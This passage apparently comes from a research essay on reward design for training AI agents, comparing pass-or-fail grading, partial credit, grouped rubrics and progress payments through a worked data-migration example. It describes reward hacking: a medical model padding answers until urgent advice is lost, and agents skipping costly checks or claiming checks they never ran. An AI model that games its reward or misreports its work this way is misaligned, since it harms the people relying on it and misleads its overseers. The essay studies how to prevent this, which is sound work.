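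Pass-or-fail training made no progress. Training with partial credit alone improved the pass rate for about 100 steps and then stalled, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test. But when the researchers switched from partial credit to pass-or-fail grading during training, the model eventually solved nearly every puzzle in the family.

For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of the programs were fully correct. Then the success rate rose sharply. Even a success rate of 0.5% gives pass-or-fail training a usable signal, because about 8% of groups of 16 programs will contain a success. With 48 puzzles per step, that is three or four useful groups.

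The model needed partial credit here to reach its first successes and pass-or-fail grading to get beyond them. But the puzzles were unusually favourable to this kind of jump because they all belonged to one family, so once the model had discovered the main strategy for one puzzle, it could apply it to the others. Learning to compare migrated records does not by itself teach an agent to keep a promise about a budget or a meeting.

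Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, also started with a model that almost never succeeded, and gave credit for even smaller steps. A program earned 0.2 for being valid Python, 0.4 for running without an error and 0.6 for printing anything at all. Beyond that it earned

0.6 + 0.4 × (tests passed / total tests)

This design was meant to address a problem in an earlier benchmark, where about a quarter of the failures were programs that produced no output, sometimes because they computed an answer but didn't print it. A pass-or-fail reward gives such a program the same score as one that doesn't run.

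Sijwali and Saha tested their model on only 20 problems. After training, the best version wrote valid Python for 60% of them, compared with 45% before. It passed at least one test on one problem (5%), while the other versions passed none. Two other versions trained with reinforcement learning wrote valid Python less often than the original model. Sijwali and Saha did not train a version on a pass-or-fail reward for comparison, but they list this as future work.

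The reported average rewards don't fit the formula either. The score above made up 60% of the total reward and a security score made up the other 40%, and every model had a perfect security score. A model that writes valid Python 45% of the time should therefore average at least 0.45, but the reported figure is 0.40. The final test may have used a different reward calculation.

The study therefore supports staged credit only weakly, and its stages would be dangerous for grading promises. A program can earn 60% of the full score by printing a word unrelated to the problem. In the migration example, an agent would similarly get 60% of the credit for sending the customer any message on Friday.

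### Following instructions and answering science questions

He and colleagues' experiment, in which a mixture of rewards did worse than pass-or-fail grading, is closer to grading a promise. A response to a complicated request has to meet several separate criteria, as an agent has to do several separate parts. He and colleagues trained the model Llama 4 Maverick with three rewards and tested each version on their own benchmark, AdvancedIF. The columns give the percentage of responses that met every criterion:

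| Reward in training | Complex requests | Instructions from earlier in a conversation | Standing instructions from the operator | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| Pass-or-fail | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Half pass-or-fail, half partial credit | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |
| Partial credit | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |

Pass-or-fail grading had the highest average. The researchers suggest that it makes the model attend to every criterion rather than only some, and that partial credit may pass on more of the judge's mistakes about individual criteria. The test also favours the pass-or-fail reward, since it gave no credit to a response that met nine criteria out of ten.

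The mixture's reported average of 55.7 is probably an error. Its three results average 52.8, and 55.7 is also its result for complex requests. If the three results are right, the mixture did worse on average than partial credit. We can be fairly sure that pass-or-fail grading came first overall, but not whether partial credit or the mixture came second.

The results also vary by category more than the averages suggest. Partial credit made the model worse at complex requests than it had been before training, but it beat pass-or-fail grading by eight points on instructions from earlier in the conversation. That category was the largest, with 736 of the 1,645 conversations. If every conversation counted equally, pass-or-fail grading's overall lead over partial credit would shrink from 4.5 points to about 2.

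Keeping a promise also depends on acting on something from earlier, so that column is the most relevant here. He and colleagues don't explain the result, and it may not recur in another training run, but it is still a reason not to treat their experiment as clear evidence for pass-or-fail grading on promises.

Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics*, found an advantage for partial credit. They trained two models on about 10,000 questions from physics, chemistry, finance and other subjects. One reward depended only on the final answer. The other gave weighted credit for correct intermediate results and sound steps, but gave full credit whenever all the factual criteria were met, regardless of how the judge rated the steps.

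On twelve sets of test questions, the smaller model averaged 43.6% with the criterion-based reward and 42.9% with the answer-only reward. The larger model averaged 53.7% and 52.3%. These gains are modest, and partial credit may not account for all of them. For the answer-only reward, a program compared the answers, while a language model judged the criteria. The language model may have recognised correct answers that the program rejected. The researchers also reported the best of several saved versions for each method, which makes small differences less reliable.

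Adding a second technique, called RGR-GRPO, produced a larger improvement. The model first makes seven attempts. If none meets every criterion, the training program shows the model its best attempt and the criteria that attempt failed, then prompts it to try again. The revised answer becomes the eighth attempt in the group. This raised the larger model's score from 53.7% to 55.8% and the smaller one's from 43.6% to 45.5%.

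The revision may give the group a complete answer. Adding a correct program worked for Li and colleagues for the same reason. A grader of promises could do the same by telling the agent that it hadn't checked the records and giving it another attempt to finish the job. The designer would need to make sure that the agent later does the check without the reminder.

### What explains the different results

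How often the model succeeded before training accounts for much of the disagreement:

| Study | Full success at the start | What earned partial credit | Effect of partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | None in 128 attempts | Tests passed | Necessary at first, insufficient alone |
| Li and colleagues | Often enough for pass-or-fail training to work | Tests passed | Faster start with GRPO, no reliable gain at the end |
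| He and colleagues | 51% of the benchmark | Criteria met | Lower average, but better on earlier instructions |
| Bi and colleagues | 37% and 45% of the test questions | Correct results and sound steps | Small gain |
| Sijwali and Saha | Not one test passed on 20 problems | Valid code, output and tests passed | Unclear, with no pass-or-fail comparison |

Once a group contains a complete attempt, pass-or-fail grading can teach the missing part very well. Suppose one of eight attempts does the whole migration and the other seven skip only the check. Leaving costs aside, the complete attempt has an advantage of 87.5 under pass-or-fail grading and 17.5 under partial credit. All eight attempts did the other three parts, so the check is what separates the complete attempt from the rest, and pass-or-fail grading encourages it five times as strongly. (Versions of GRPO that divide by the spread of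 the scores remove this difference.)

The results also depend on whether a higher partial score means the model is closer to finishing. Sun and colleagues' tests led the model to its first solutions, but no further. In Li and colleagues' problems, a shortcut that looked fast could pass most tests even though it could not be developed into a full solution. Bi and colleagues gave credit for correct intermediate results, which are often steps toward the final answer. Their rule for full credit kept the judge's opinion of the method from outweighing a correct result.

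A designer can look for this problem before training. For a sample of failed attempts, the designer can estimate how much more the agent would have had to do, or undo, to keep the promise, and then check whether the attempts with higher scores needed less. The designer can also test whether the judge responds to the evidence. *MetaRubric* (2026) examines whether a judge still gives credit for a criterion after the researchers remove the evidence for it. In the migration, the designer would delete the comparison log and have the judge grade the attempt again. If the score stays at 100, it doesn't depend on evidence that the agent did the check.

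The choice of final test matters too. Li, Sun and He and their colleagues all counted only complete successes, and Bi and colleagues counted correct answers. None of these tests measures the value of an incomplete result, so they could not have detected an agent that finishes slightly fewer jobs but leaves customers with much more useful work when it fails. This makes the gains from partial credit in two of the studies more impressive, and the losses in the others weaker evidence than they seem for a customer who would be glad to have most of the migration.

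### How far this applies to promises

None of these studies trained an agent on keeping promises, and as of October 2026 no published study appears to have done so. Tang and colleagues and *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* both tested whether existing models kept their word.

The closest training study is probably *AgentLTL* (2026), which covers tool-using agents that must follow set procedures. Its reward combined procedural compliance, answer correctness, and how closely the agent's record of actions matched a model record. During GRPO training, average compliance on separate test tasks rose from 0.511 to 0.770 and correctness from 0.296 to 0.728. A graded reward can therefore train an agent to follow a procedure more closely, but these figures don't show whether a pass-or-fail reward would have done better.

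The study combined several measures because an agent rewarded only for compliance could avoid breaking rules by doing almost nothing, much as an agent can avoid breaking promises by making none.

There are two more reasons for caution. A program's tests all probe the same piece of work, and a program that fails some of them may be useless. The parts of a promise are often useful separately. The staff benefit from an updated guide even if the agent never checks the records, so partial credit measures something real in the migration that it may not measure in code. (Easy parts can still earn enough to make up for a missed vital one, as in the medical training that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes.)

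The other reason is that the models in these studies mostly failed because they couldn't do better. A correct program scored highest under either reward, and writing one didn't require the model to give up reward on another task. Bi and colleagues came closest to including such a trade-off, with a small penalty for long answers. The migration agent, however, can do the check but loses 30 points on its own task if it does.

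That cost can reverse the direction of training. In the same group of one complete migration and seven that skip only the check, subtracting the costs under partial credit leaves the complete attempt with 48 and the others with 58 each. The complete attempt therefore has an advantage of −8.75 and becomes less likely. Under pass-or-fail grading, it nets 48 while the others net −22 each, so its advantage is +61.25. Unlike progress rewards that leave the best policy unchanged, partial credit makes skipping the check the best policy here. A warm-up with partial credit could therefore train the agent to skip the check before the designer switches to pass-or-fail grading, and there might then be no complete attempts left to reward.

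An experiment on promises would need to separate these two kinds of near-miss. It could give some agents promises with parts that are difficult but don't set back their other goals, and give other agents promises with parts that are easy but do set back those goals, then train both groups under each reward. The researchers should report both how many promises the agents kept in full and how much of the promised value the creditors received, because a reward could improve one measure while making the other worse.

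## Stopping easy parts from paying for a skipped hard one

Suppose one agent moves the records and checks them, but never updates the guide or notifies the staff. Another agent moves the records and skips the check, but updates the guide and notifies the staff. Partial credit gives the first agent 70 points and the second 80. The second agent made up for the missing check with two parts that together took 7 points of effort, when the check would have taken 30. A weighted sum always allows this compensation between parts, because a point of credit counts the same whichever part it came from.

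### Higher scores and worse medical advice

The best evidence that trained models use easy parts to make up for skipped hard ones comes from medical advice, not promises. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on patients' questions, each with a checklist of roughly 30 criteria. A language model judged each answer against every criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria the answer met.

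The researchers then scored the model on coverage and appropriateness. They measured coverage with detailed checklists written for each test question, much like those used in training. They measured appropriateness with criteria that practising doctors wrote and the researchers kept out of training. These criteria test whether the answer gets the decision right for the particular patient, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly.

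Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0, averaged over three runs. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, fell from 62.5 to 29.5 on appropriateness. When the researchers repeated the smaller model's training and tested it every 50 steps, most of the drop in appropriateness had happened by the first test.

After training, the model wrote about four times as much. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", it replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria. One criterion requires that the advice to seek emergency care not get lost in a long text.

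A language model applied the doctors' criteria and agreed with doctors slightly less than the average doctor did (balanced F1 of 0.62 against 0.65). But two language models that compared the answers without any criteria also chose the untrained model's answers, in 66% and 94% of the pairs on which they reached a stable decision.

The researchers blame the fixed share of the reward that each criterion earns however hard it is to meet, which lets the model gain reward most easily by meeting the easy ones. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had earlier reported a similar reversal. In that study, judges with a checklist preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical prompts, while judges without one preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The paper attributes this to checklists leaving out qualities such as precision, relevance and conciseness. If that is right, the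 remedy is a better checklist, and changing how the points are combined should matter much less.

### Testing the possible causes

To find out which explanation was right, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* changed one thing at a time:

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
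| Weighted sum, with triple weight on critical criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, with a strong penalty for departing from the original model | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| Weighted sum, with one added criterion on appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Halving the length limit made the answers 42% shorter but barely improved them. Tripling the weight of critical criteria and removing the credit for formatting and duplicate items didn't help either. A KL penalty, which penalizes departures from the original model, restored most of the appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop most of the learning. Two weaker penalties left appropriateness at 25.8 and 27.9.

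The choice of judge affected how large the fall looked but didn't explain the fall itself. A judge from another company ranked eleven models in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.84). With a judge from the same family as the training judge, appropriateness fell by only 8.2 points instead of 28.1. A designer who tests an agent with a judge from that family could miss most of the fall.

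The training data did not cause the problem. Appropriateness rose to 66.3 when the researchers trained the model to imitate example answers from the same source, without reinforcement learning.

Grouping the criteria so that several had to be met together recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points, about a third, without changing their wording, so the way the points are combined matters. Adding one criterion, which required the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking, recovered 8.2 points under the ordinary weighted sum. The researchers don't count this as part of their method because the criterion requires nearly the same thing as the doctors' criteria. Still, someone writing a grading sheet would want such a requirement, and the result gives the rival explanation some support because it suggests that omissions from the list caused part of the harm.

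A promise may be less vulnerable than medical advice. On a separate measure of appropriateness, training with a weighted sum lowered the score by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, and raised it by 16.0 in writing. Many of the medical criteria only require the answer to mention something, while the science criteria require things like a derivation. A part of a promise such as "a log shows a comparison of every record" is more like the science criteria, because naming the check does not produce a log. The agent can still make up for a skipped part with real work on the others, as the guide and the staff notice show.

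### Groups with failure clauses

The remedy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is a method called ProRubric, which works as follows:

1. Before training, a language model sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of the work. For a patient with urgent symptoms, these are ruling out emergencies, planning tests and deciding where the patient should go.
2. The language model rewrites each group as a short description of what a good answer achieves. The description ends with a failure clause, which names something that makes the group fail whatever else the answer contains.
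3. Each group receives the total weight of its criteria.
4. During training, the judge gives each group a single yes or no.
5. The reward is the weight of the groups that passed, divided by the total weight.

One training question came from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria became four groups: recognising an emergency, possible causes, tests and clear communication. An answer fails the first group if it presents the situation as non-urgent, however well it covers the rest of the group.

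If Wₖ is the weight of group k, with a total of 100, the score is

S = W₁G₁(1 − F₁) + W₂G₂(1 − F₂) + …

where Gₖ is 1 if the agent did every part of the group and 0 otherwise, and Fₖ is 1 if the failure clause applies and 0 otherwise.

In the migration, the move and the check could form a group worth 70 points, with a failure clause for exposing the records to other customers. An agent that moved and checked everything but exposed the records to other customers would get no points for the group. If the designer only deducted points for the exposure, the agent could make up the lost points on other parts.

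In *V-Rubrics*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) apply a similar veto to the whole grading sheet. They trained a model to answer questions about images and gave partial credit for each criterion it met, but one confirmed violation on a list of known pitfalls cancelled the credit for the answer and the criteria. Their model did better than one trained only on final answers, but its reward differed in other ways, so we can't tell how much the veto contributed. For a promise, a veto on all credit would suit only failures that make the rest of the work worthless.

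Grouping also makes the value of each part depend on the agent's chance of completing the others. For example, if four equal parts have a total weight of 60, each is always worth 15 points under partial credit. When they are grouped, and the agent has a 95% chance of completing each of the other three, completing the fourth adds 60 × 0.95³, or about 51 points, to its expected score. If the chance for each of the other three is only 10%, completing the fourth adds 0.06 points.

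The easy parts of a group no longer make up for a skipped hard part, but they also earn no credit on their own. An agent that has nearly mastered a group therefore has a strong reason to learn the last hard part, but almost no reason to work on a group it is very unlikely to complete. It may drop the whole group when one part takes too much effort.

The training runs don't confirm this prediction. After training, the model completed groups it had originally left one criterion short more often than groups it had left further from complete, but this also happened with the weighted sum.

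### Why the improvement stopped short

ProRubric raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 36.8 and coverage from 32.1 to 35.0. Without the failure clauses, appropriateness was 34.5, so most of the gain came from the grouping. The untrained model still scored much higher on appropriateness, at 54.1, but the researchers point out that its answers were cautious and missed most of the detailed requirements.

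They attribute the remaining loss to summing scores across groups. A model can no longer make up for a missed criterion within a group, but it can make up for a failed group by passing another, and adding material can still help it pass. ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training.

One of their own experiments casts doubt on this explanation. When they merged the whole checklist into a single group, there were no separate group scores left to add up, yet appropriateness was 36.9 and the answers were almost as long. Part of the remaining problem may be what the criteria leave out. Adding the extra criterion on appropriateness raised ProRubric's score to 43.1. Among the trained models that kept ProRubric's gain in coverage, only the one using an overall rating with the same addition (44.1) and the one trained by imitation scored higher.

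Grouping is also the wrong choice when someone wants as many separate items as possible. On a benchmark of research questions that rewards broad coverage, ProRubric scored 61.1 and the weighted sum scored 62.9. The same applies to a promise to send ten unrelated reports, because nine are still useful if the tenth is missing.

### Testing a reward by editing the work

A designer can look for compensation before training anything. The researchers took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical questions, edited them and measured how the reward changed, in points out of 100:

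| Edit | Weighted sum | Grouped word for word | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

The paraphrase shows how much the score moves when nothing important has changed. Under the weighted sum, a model could gain about 6 points overall by deleting the key advice and naming one extra item, if the two effects add up. Grouping removes the reward for naming the item, and ProRubric penalizes the needless test.

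However, deleting the key advice lowers the score only slightly under any of the three. One likely reason is that many of the original answers already failed the group containing the advice, so they had no credit there to lose. The test is therefore more informative if the designer starts from complete work.

For the migration, the designer could start with a complete attempt and one that skipped only the check, and work out what each edit should do:

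| Edit | Partial credit | Move and check grouped | What the designer wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the check and its log from the complete attempt | −20 | −70 | A fall of more than 30 |
| Remove the staff notice from the complete attempt | −15 | −15 | A fall of more than 2 |
| Add "I checked every record" to the attempt that skipped the check | 0, or +20 if the judge believes it | 0, or +70 if the judge believes it | No change |
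| Add an unrequested dashboard to either attempt | 0 | 0 | No change |

An agent that leaves out a part should lose more reward than it saves by doing so. Partial credit meets this condition for the staff notice but not for the check. The third edit shows that grouping raises the reward for a false claim that fools the judge from 20 points to 70. A designer who groups the two parts therefore needs the judge to look for the log and ignore the agent's closing message.

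### Withholding credit when a prerequisite is missing

*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* criticises weighted sums for ignoring how one criterion depends on another. It proposes a remedy called GEAR, which reduces the credit for a part when its prerequisite is missing.

Before training, a language model reads the question and its criteria and decides which criteria depend on which. During training, the judge estimates the probability pᵢ that the response meets criterion i. GEAR then processes the criteria in order, prerequisites first, and computes an adjusted probability

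qᵢ = pᵢ × product over the prerequisites j of (qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ) × λ)

where λ is the share of credit that survives if the prerequisite is missing. By default, λ is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite and 0.2 for a strong one. It is 0 if the criterion doesn't apply at all without the other. The score is the weighted sum of the adjusted probabilities.

Suppose moving the records is a strong prerequisite for the staff notice. If the agent sent the notice but certainly didn't move the records, the notice earns 15 × 0.2 = 3 points instead of 15. If the judge is 70% sure that the agent moved them, the notice earns 15 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 11.4.

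This alone does not stop the agent from skipping the check. Although the check depends on the move, no other part depends on the check yet, so the agent still scores 80 without it. The designer could decide that nobody should direct the staff to unchecked records and make the check a strong prerequisite for the notice. Skipping the check then earns 50 + 15 + 3 = 68 points and nets 46, while doing the whole job nets 48. With a weak prerequisite, skipping the check nets 52, so the agent would skip it again.

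The researchers trained two models on medical, writing and legal tasks and compared GEAR with a flat weighted sum and with hard gating, which withholds all credit when a prerequisite is missing:

| Model | Flat sum | Hard gating | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

It matters which criteria depend on which. On the medical tasks, GEAR scored 62.9 with the first model, but randomly rearranging the links between criteria reduced this to 55.8, just below the flat sum's 56.7. A simpler remedy also helped. Writing each prerequisite into the wording of the criterion and using the flat sum raised the average across both models from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR. For the migration, the designer could reword the staff notice criterion as "the records are in the new system and everyone on the staff list received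 a message about it".

These scores come from checklists like those used in training, and the medical study found that such scores can rise while the answers get worse. But GEAR also has some independent support from a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, in which people preferred GEAR's answer in 72.9% of the pairs that were not ties.

Hard gating's poor results are harder to reconcile with ProRubric's, because both methods withhold credit completely. The difference may come from how many separate judgments each method needs. Under hard gating, one wrong finding about a prerequisite removes the credit for everything that depends on it. In 300 human-labelled cases, hard gating preserved only 23% of the credit for criteria whose prerequisites were met, while GEAR preserved 65%. Under ProRubric, the judge makes one finding on the whole group, so a small mistake about a single criterion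 doesn't necessarily decide the result.

### Does grouping leave too little to learn from?

One objection to grouping is that, like pass-or-fail grading, it loses the signal that separates a poor answer from a slightly better one. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) argues for separate credit because early in training, when most answers are poor, an answer that meets one criterion out of three should rank above one that meets none. Adding up the separate scores also averages out independent errors by the judge. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) gives the example of a model that rewrites search queries. Even if every rewrite fails to find the answer, one may recover the name of the key person or thing, and a graded reward can favour it.

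The objection is strongest against a single large group. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged the whole checklist into one group, all eight attempts received the same reward in between 63% and 66% of sets. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* used different models and questions, but reported far fewer ties under an ordinary weighted sum, with equal rewards for only 5.8% of pairs of medical attempts and 20.6% of pairs of science attempts. Even so, the model with one large group learned something, reaching a coverage of 33.5, compared with 35.0 for ProRubric.

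Splitting the parts into a few smaller groups removes much of the problem. The agent in the last section that had a 74% chance of keeping each of ten parts failed all eight attempts in about two thirds of its sets. If the designer splits the ten parts into two equally weighted groups of five, all eight attempts earn the same score only about 2% of the time. This works only if the agent can complete at least one group. If it never does the check, every attempt gets zero for the group containing it.

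The judge can also give a group partial credit without adding up its criteria one by one. In one version of ProRubric, the judge rated each group from 0 to 3. Appropriateness was 36.3 and coverage was 35.1, about the same as with yes-or-no findings, so the researchers don't claim that strict grouping is better. In all the successful versions, no criterion earns a separate reward.

A graded group would suit the migration well. If the judge gives an unchecked move one third of the group's 70 points, an agent that skips the check scores about 53 and nets 31 after subtracting its effort. Finishing the job nets 48, so the agent still does better by running the check. If the check comes to require too much effort, the agent still makes the move, because a third of 70 is more than the 15 points of effort the move takes. With the original effort figures, any rating between about 22% and 57% of the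 group's weight would have both effects.

### Adjusting the scores or weights instead

Fan and colleagues found that a judge scores some criteria more sharply than others. When they tried to even out the difference, the share of answer sets that a small judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because the adjustment magnified the judge's random errors on the criteria it judged least clearly.

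They had more success with clipping. For each set of answers, they estimated a typical low and high score and limited all scores to that range, so that one extremely confident judgment couldn't outweigh several ordinary ones. The same judge then ranked 77.2% of the sets correctly. A model trained on the clipped scores scored 52.2 on a writing benchmark, compared with 45.8 for one trained on the original scores.

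These results are compatible with the case for grouping, because Fan and colleagues define the better answer as the one that meets more criteria. By that standard, a migration with a guide and a staff notice but no check is better than a checked migration with neither. Clipping can stop the judge's confidence about an easy part from inflating that part's value, but the part still earns its ordinary credit, which can make up for a missed hard part.

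Their work gives designers a reason to be careful with yes-or-no findings. When they reduced each of the small judge's scores to yes or no, the judge ranked only 31.4% of the sets correctly, largely because so many answers tied. Official importance weights also lowered accuracy in four of ten comparisons and left it unchanged in two. That fits the medical experiment, where tripling the weight of critical criteria didn't help.

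*Rubric Dropout* (2026) keeps the weighted sum but randomly leaves out criteria during training. This may make it harder for a model to learn one judge's preferences. But the check would still be worth about 20 points on average, so an agent that saves 30 by skipping it would have little reason to change.

*MetaRubric* instead raises the weights of the kinds of criteria that the model keeps missing. It adjusts similar criteria together, since errors on a single one are too rare to be a reliable guide, and keeps the average adjustment at zero. If the agent kept skipping checks, their weight would rise, and once it passed 30 points, the agent would gain more by doing the check in the migration than by skipping it. The designer should still report the result using the original weights, because the customer's loss from a missing check doesn't grow when the agent skips it more often.

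## Paying for progress when the work spans several episodes

So far a single episode has done all the work on the migration. A bigger job may take several, and the training program may compute a reward after each. Suppose that three episodes work on the records, not counting the one in which the agent made the promise, and that each earns the weight of the parts it completes:

| Episode | Work available | Reward | Cost | Net |
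|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Move the records | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| Second | Update the guide and notify the staff | 30 | 7 | 23 |
| Third | Check the records | 20 | 30 | −10 |

The agent doesn't do the check in the third episode, but it has already earned 80 points in the first two for progress on a promise it never completed. Partial credit had the same result within one episode, but the designer could then lower the score for the whole job once the check turned out to be missing. When the work spans several episodes, the program may have rewarded the move days before anyone knew the check hadn't been done.

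### Progress payments that cancel out

Reward shaping means giving a learner extra rewards for progress. Early versions often backfired. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) describes how a learner that got a bonus for reaching some point, and lost nothing by leaving it, could gain more by returning again and again. An agent rewarded this way could move the records, move them back, and get another 50 points by moving them again.

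In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state of the task a number called its potential, Φ. A step from state s to state s′ then earns an extra

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one. With γ at 1, the extra reward is simply the rise in potential. If the potential of the migration is the weight of the parts done so far, moving the records earns 50 points and moving them back costs 50.

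Over a job that passes through the states s₀, s₁, … s_N, the extra rewards add up to

(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + (Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_N₋₁)) = Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. (With γ below 1, the total is γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).) The starting potential is the same whatever the agent does. If the final potential is the same too, the payments add an equal amount to every course of action, and whichever was best without them is still best. The agent merely hears sooner that it is on the right track.

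### The condition for tasks that end

The final potential usually differs between outcomes. In Grześ's example, a learner can end in a state with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, or in one with no reward and a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the learner compares 100 + 10γ with 1,000γ and prefers the unrewarded state whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

Grześ shows that the designer can prevent this by setting the potential to zero wherever the run stops. Giving no extra reward for the last step, as he had earlier suggested, isn't enough, because the potentials may already differ one step before the end. In the migration, the agent would still keep the 80 points it had collected by then.

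Suppose the designer really wants the whole job done, scores it pass-or-fail, and adds progress payments to speed up the learning:

| | Whole job | Everything except the check |
|---|---|---|
| Records moved | +50 | +50 |
| Guide updated and staff notified | +30 | +30 |
| Potential falls from 80 to 0 at the end | −80 | −80 |
| Pass-or-fail reward | +100 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 0 |
| Net of costs | 48 | −22 |

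Pass-or-fail grading alone gives the same totals. If the work is left unfinished, the agent has to return all the reward it received for progress.

The designer must also decide when the work has stopped. Grześ points out that a state can be the end of one run and an intermediate point in another. An unchecked migration on Friday evening is a final state if the promise expires then, but an intermediate one if the customer gives the agent until Monday to put it right.

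*HarnessMDP* (2026) proves the same result for training a controller that manages the software around a language model, but its experiments set every potential to zero and so reward only the final result. Other bonuses don't have that guarantee. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that even a one-time bonus for a milestone can change which course of action is best, and that a bonus repeated at every step can give an agent more reward for putting off finishing.

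*Tev* (2026), which trains agents on long tasks, deliberately gives up the guarantee so that partial progress keeps its reward. It retains the weaker property that any passing run outscores any failing run. Partial credit also has this property in the migration, where the whole job scores 100 and anything else scores at most 85. But the property applies to scores before costs are subtracted, so the agent still does better by skipping the check.

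### When a later episode pays the money back

The proof sums the rewards across the whole job, but a training program that optimizes each episode for its own reward never computes that sum. The first episode keeps its 50 points, the second keeps its 30, and the third loses 80.

Suppose the agent can move the records in two ways in the first episode. It loses 15 points if it keeps the originals and 5 if it deletes them along the way. Nobody can do the check without the originals, so an agent that counted the reward for the whole job would keep them. It would net 48 points, compared with −12 if it deleted them and then did the two small parts. But an agent that counted only the first episode's reward would delete them, because it would net 45 points by deleting them and 35 by keeping them. It would then lose 80 points in the third episode on Friday whatever it did there, and the training program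 would never connect that loss to the deletion.

If the originals have survived, the agent in the third episode has a reason to do the check, since the pass-or-fail reward of 100 is far more than the cost of 30. Taking back the 80 points doesn't add to that reason, because every attempt at the third episode starts from the same state and loses the same 80, which cancels out when the program subtracts the average. If the loss falls only on episodes that take up the job, it could even do harm, because the agent would end up at −10 for finishing the job and would do better not to take it up at all.

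The designer could instead reset the potential to zero at the end of each episode, as if the work ended there. The agent in the first episode would then lose its 50 points as soon as it earned them, so it would have no reason to give up 15 points to move the records.

Another option is to wait until Friday and assign the final result to all three episodes. *Agentic Memory* (2026) does something similar when training agents to manage their own memory. It computes an advantage from the final outcome and applies it to every earlier step. In *Learning to Remember* (2026), the reward for a session in which an agent stores information is the average result of the later sessions in which it answers questions, plus a separate amount for valid tool calls.

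This gives the first episode a reason to keep the originals, but its reward now also depends on what the third episode does. If the third episode does the check only one time in ten, the first can expect to gain 10 points and lose 15 by moving the records, so training will discourage it from moving them. *ECHO* (2026) makes a related criticism of giving every step the same credit, which is simple but produces a noisy signal because only a few steps in a long task may have contributed to the result.

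### Holding back part of each payment

People who commission buildings have the same difficulty, because they pay as the work proceeds but want the builder to come back for the last repairs. Many hold back a share of each payment until the work is complete, which Americans call retainage and the British call retention.

*Payments under Fixed-Price Construction Contracts* (2014), a standard clause in the US government's purchasing rules, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), requires the government to pay at least monthly for work that meets the contract's standards. The government pays in full if progress has been satisfactory. Otherwise, the contracting officer may withhold up to 10% until it is. Once the work is substantially complete, the officer keeps only what the government needs for its protection and releases the rest. A Department of Veterans Affairs version, *Payments Under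 Fixed-Price Construction Contracts (Including NAS-CPM)* (2018), also allows officers to withhold funds near the end of a job so that the builder corrects deficiencies and finishes on time.

British retention rates are lower. The UK government's *Late payments consultation* of 2025 gives a typical rate of 3 to 5% of the contract value. The client usually releases half at completion and the other half after a further 12 to 24 months, during which the builder has to fix any defects that appear.

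Now suppose the designer holds back 25% of the first 80 points of the migration and gives the 20 points to the episode that finishes the job:

| Episode | Reward for its own work | Share of the holdback | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 37.5 | 0 | 15 | 22.5 |
| Second | 22.5 | 0 | 7 | 15.5 |
| Third, if it does the check | 20 | 20 | 30 | 10 |

The check is now worth 40 points to the third episode, so that episode gains by doing it, and the first two episodes still gain from their work. If the third episode skips the check, nobody receives the 20 points, and the three episodes together earn 60 instead of 100. A missing check therefore lowers the total by 40 points, the same as the deduction in the single-episode comparison, but here the loss falls on the episode that can still prevent it.

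If h is the share held back, the third episode gains by doing the check when

20 + 80h > 30

so h has to be above 12.5%. The usual building rates would be too low. At the American ceiling of 10%, the check is worth 28 points, and at 5% it is worth 24. There is an upper limit as well, because the guide is worth 15 points and costs 5, and once the designer holds back more than two thirds, updating it no longer pays. If the check costs 60, the designer has to hold back more than half, which is still possible. At a cost of 90 the share would have to exceed 87.5%, and the earlier episodes would stop work. It is better then to leave the holdback at 25% and accept a migration without the check.

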